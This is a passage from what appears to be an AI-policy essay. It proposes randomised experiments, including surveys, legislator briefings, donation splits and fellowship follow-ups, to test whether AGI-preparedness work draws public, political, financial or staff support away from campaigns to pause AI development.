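Testing the effect on public opinion would be fairly simple. Researchers could randomly assign people to read one of five texts. The first would be about something unrelated. The second would describe preparations for "when AGI arrives", and the third would describe the same preparations in case governments allow AGI, with a pause listed among the options. The fourth would make the case for a pause, and the fifth would make the same case and then add the conditional description of the preparations.

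A survey experiment could reuse questions from *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which measured support for slowing AI and for banning advanced AI separately, with three statements for each that people rated from 1 to 7. One statement proposed a global ban on data centres large enough to train AI smarter than humans. Researchers should also offer to send an email to each participant's legislator, since people may say they support a ban without doing anything about it.

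| Result | What it would mean |
| --- | --- |
| The "when" text lowers support for a pause and the conditional text doesn't | The wording does the damage, and writers can repair it in a sentence |
| Both texts lower support | The subject itself reassures people, so the diversion objection is right about public opinion |
| Both texts raise support | The complement reply is right about public opinion |
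| Adding preparations to the case for a pause makes it less persuasive | Campaigners have a reason to keep the two apart |
| None of the texts about preparations makes a difference | The dispute should move to staff, money and lobbying |

The researchers would need about 4,000 people per text, or 20,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 65% to 62%. That is about twice as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited. With a smaller sample, a finding of "no effect" would have the same weakness as the one about climate donations.

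Legislators' views matter more than the public's, but there are far fewer legislators to study. ControlAI could randomly assign half of the lawmakers it briefs to hear about superintelligence alone and half to hear about superintelligence and preparation, then compare how many in each group sign its statement. With the 279 lawmakers it had briefed by March 2026, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 17 percentage points or more, so it could miss a smaller loss of support that would still decide a close vote.

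An experiment with real money could test whether preparedness groups draw donations away from a pause campaign. Researchers might give each of several hundred effective altruist donors £100 to divide among charities that include a pause campaign, and add two preparedness groups to the list for a random half of them. Comparing the two halves would show which charities lost donations to the new groups. If the new groups received £20 on average, with £15 of it coming from global health charities and £1 from the pause campaign, preparedness would be competing for donations much more with global health than with the pause campaign.

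Fellowships that train people for preparedness work could test whether they draw people away from pause campaigns by following up the applicants who only just got in and those who only just missed out, who should be much alike. If 12 of every 100 who missed out were working for pause campaigns three years later, compared with two of every 100 who got in, the fellowship would have drawn away about ten people for every 100 places. If both figures were two, it would have drawn away nobody.
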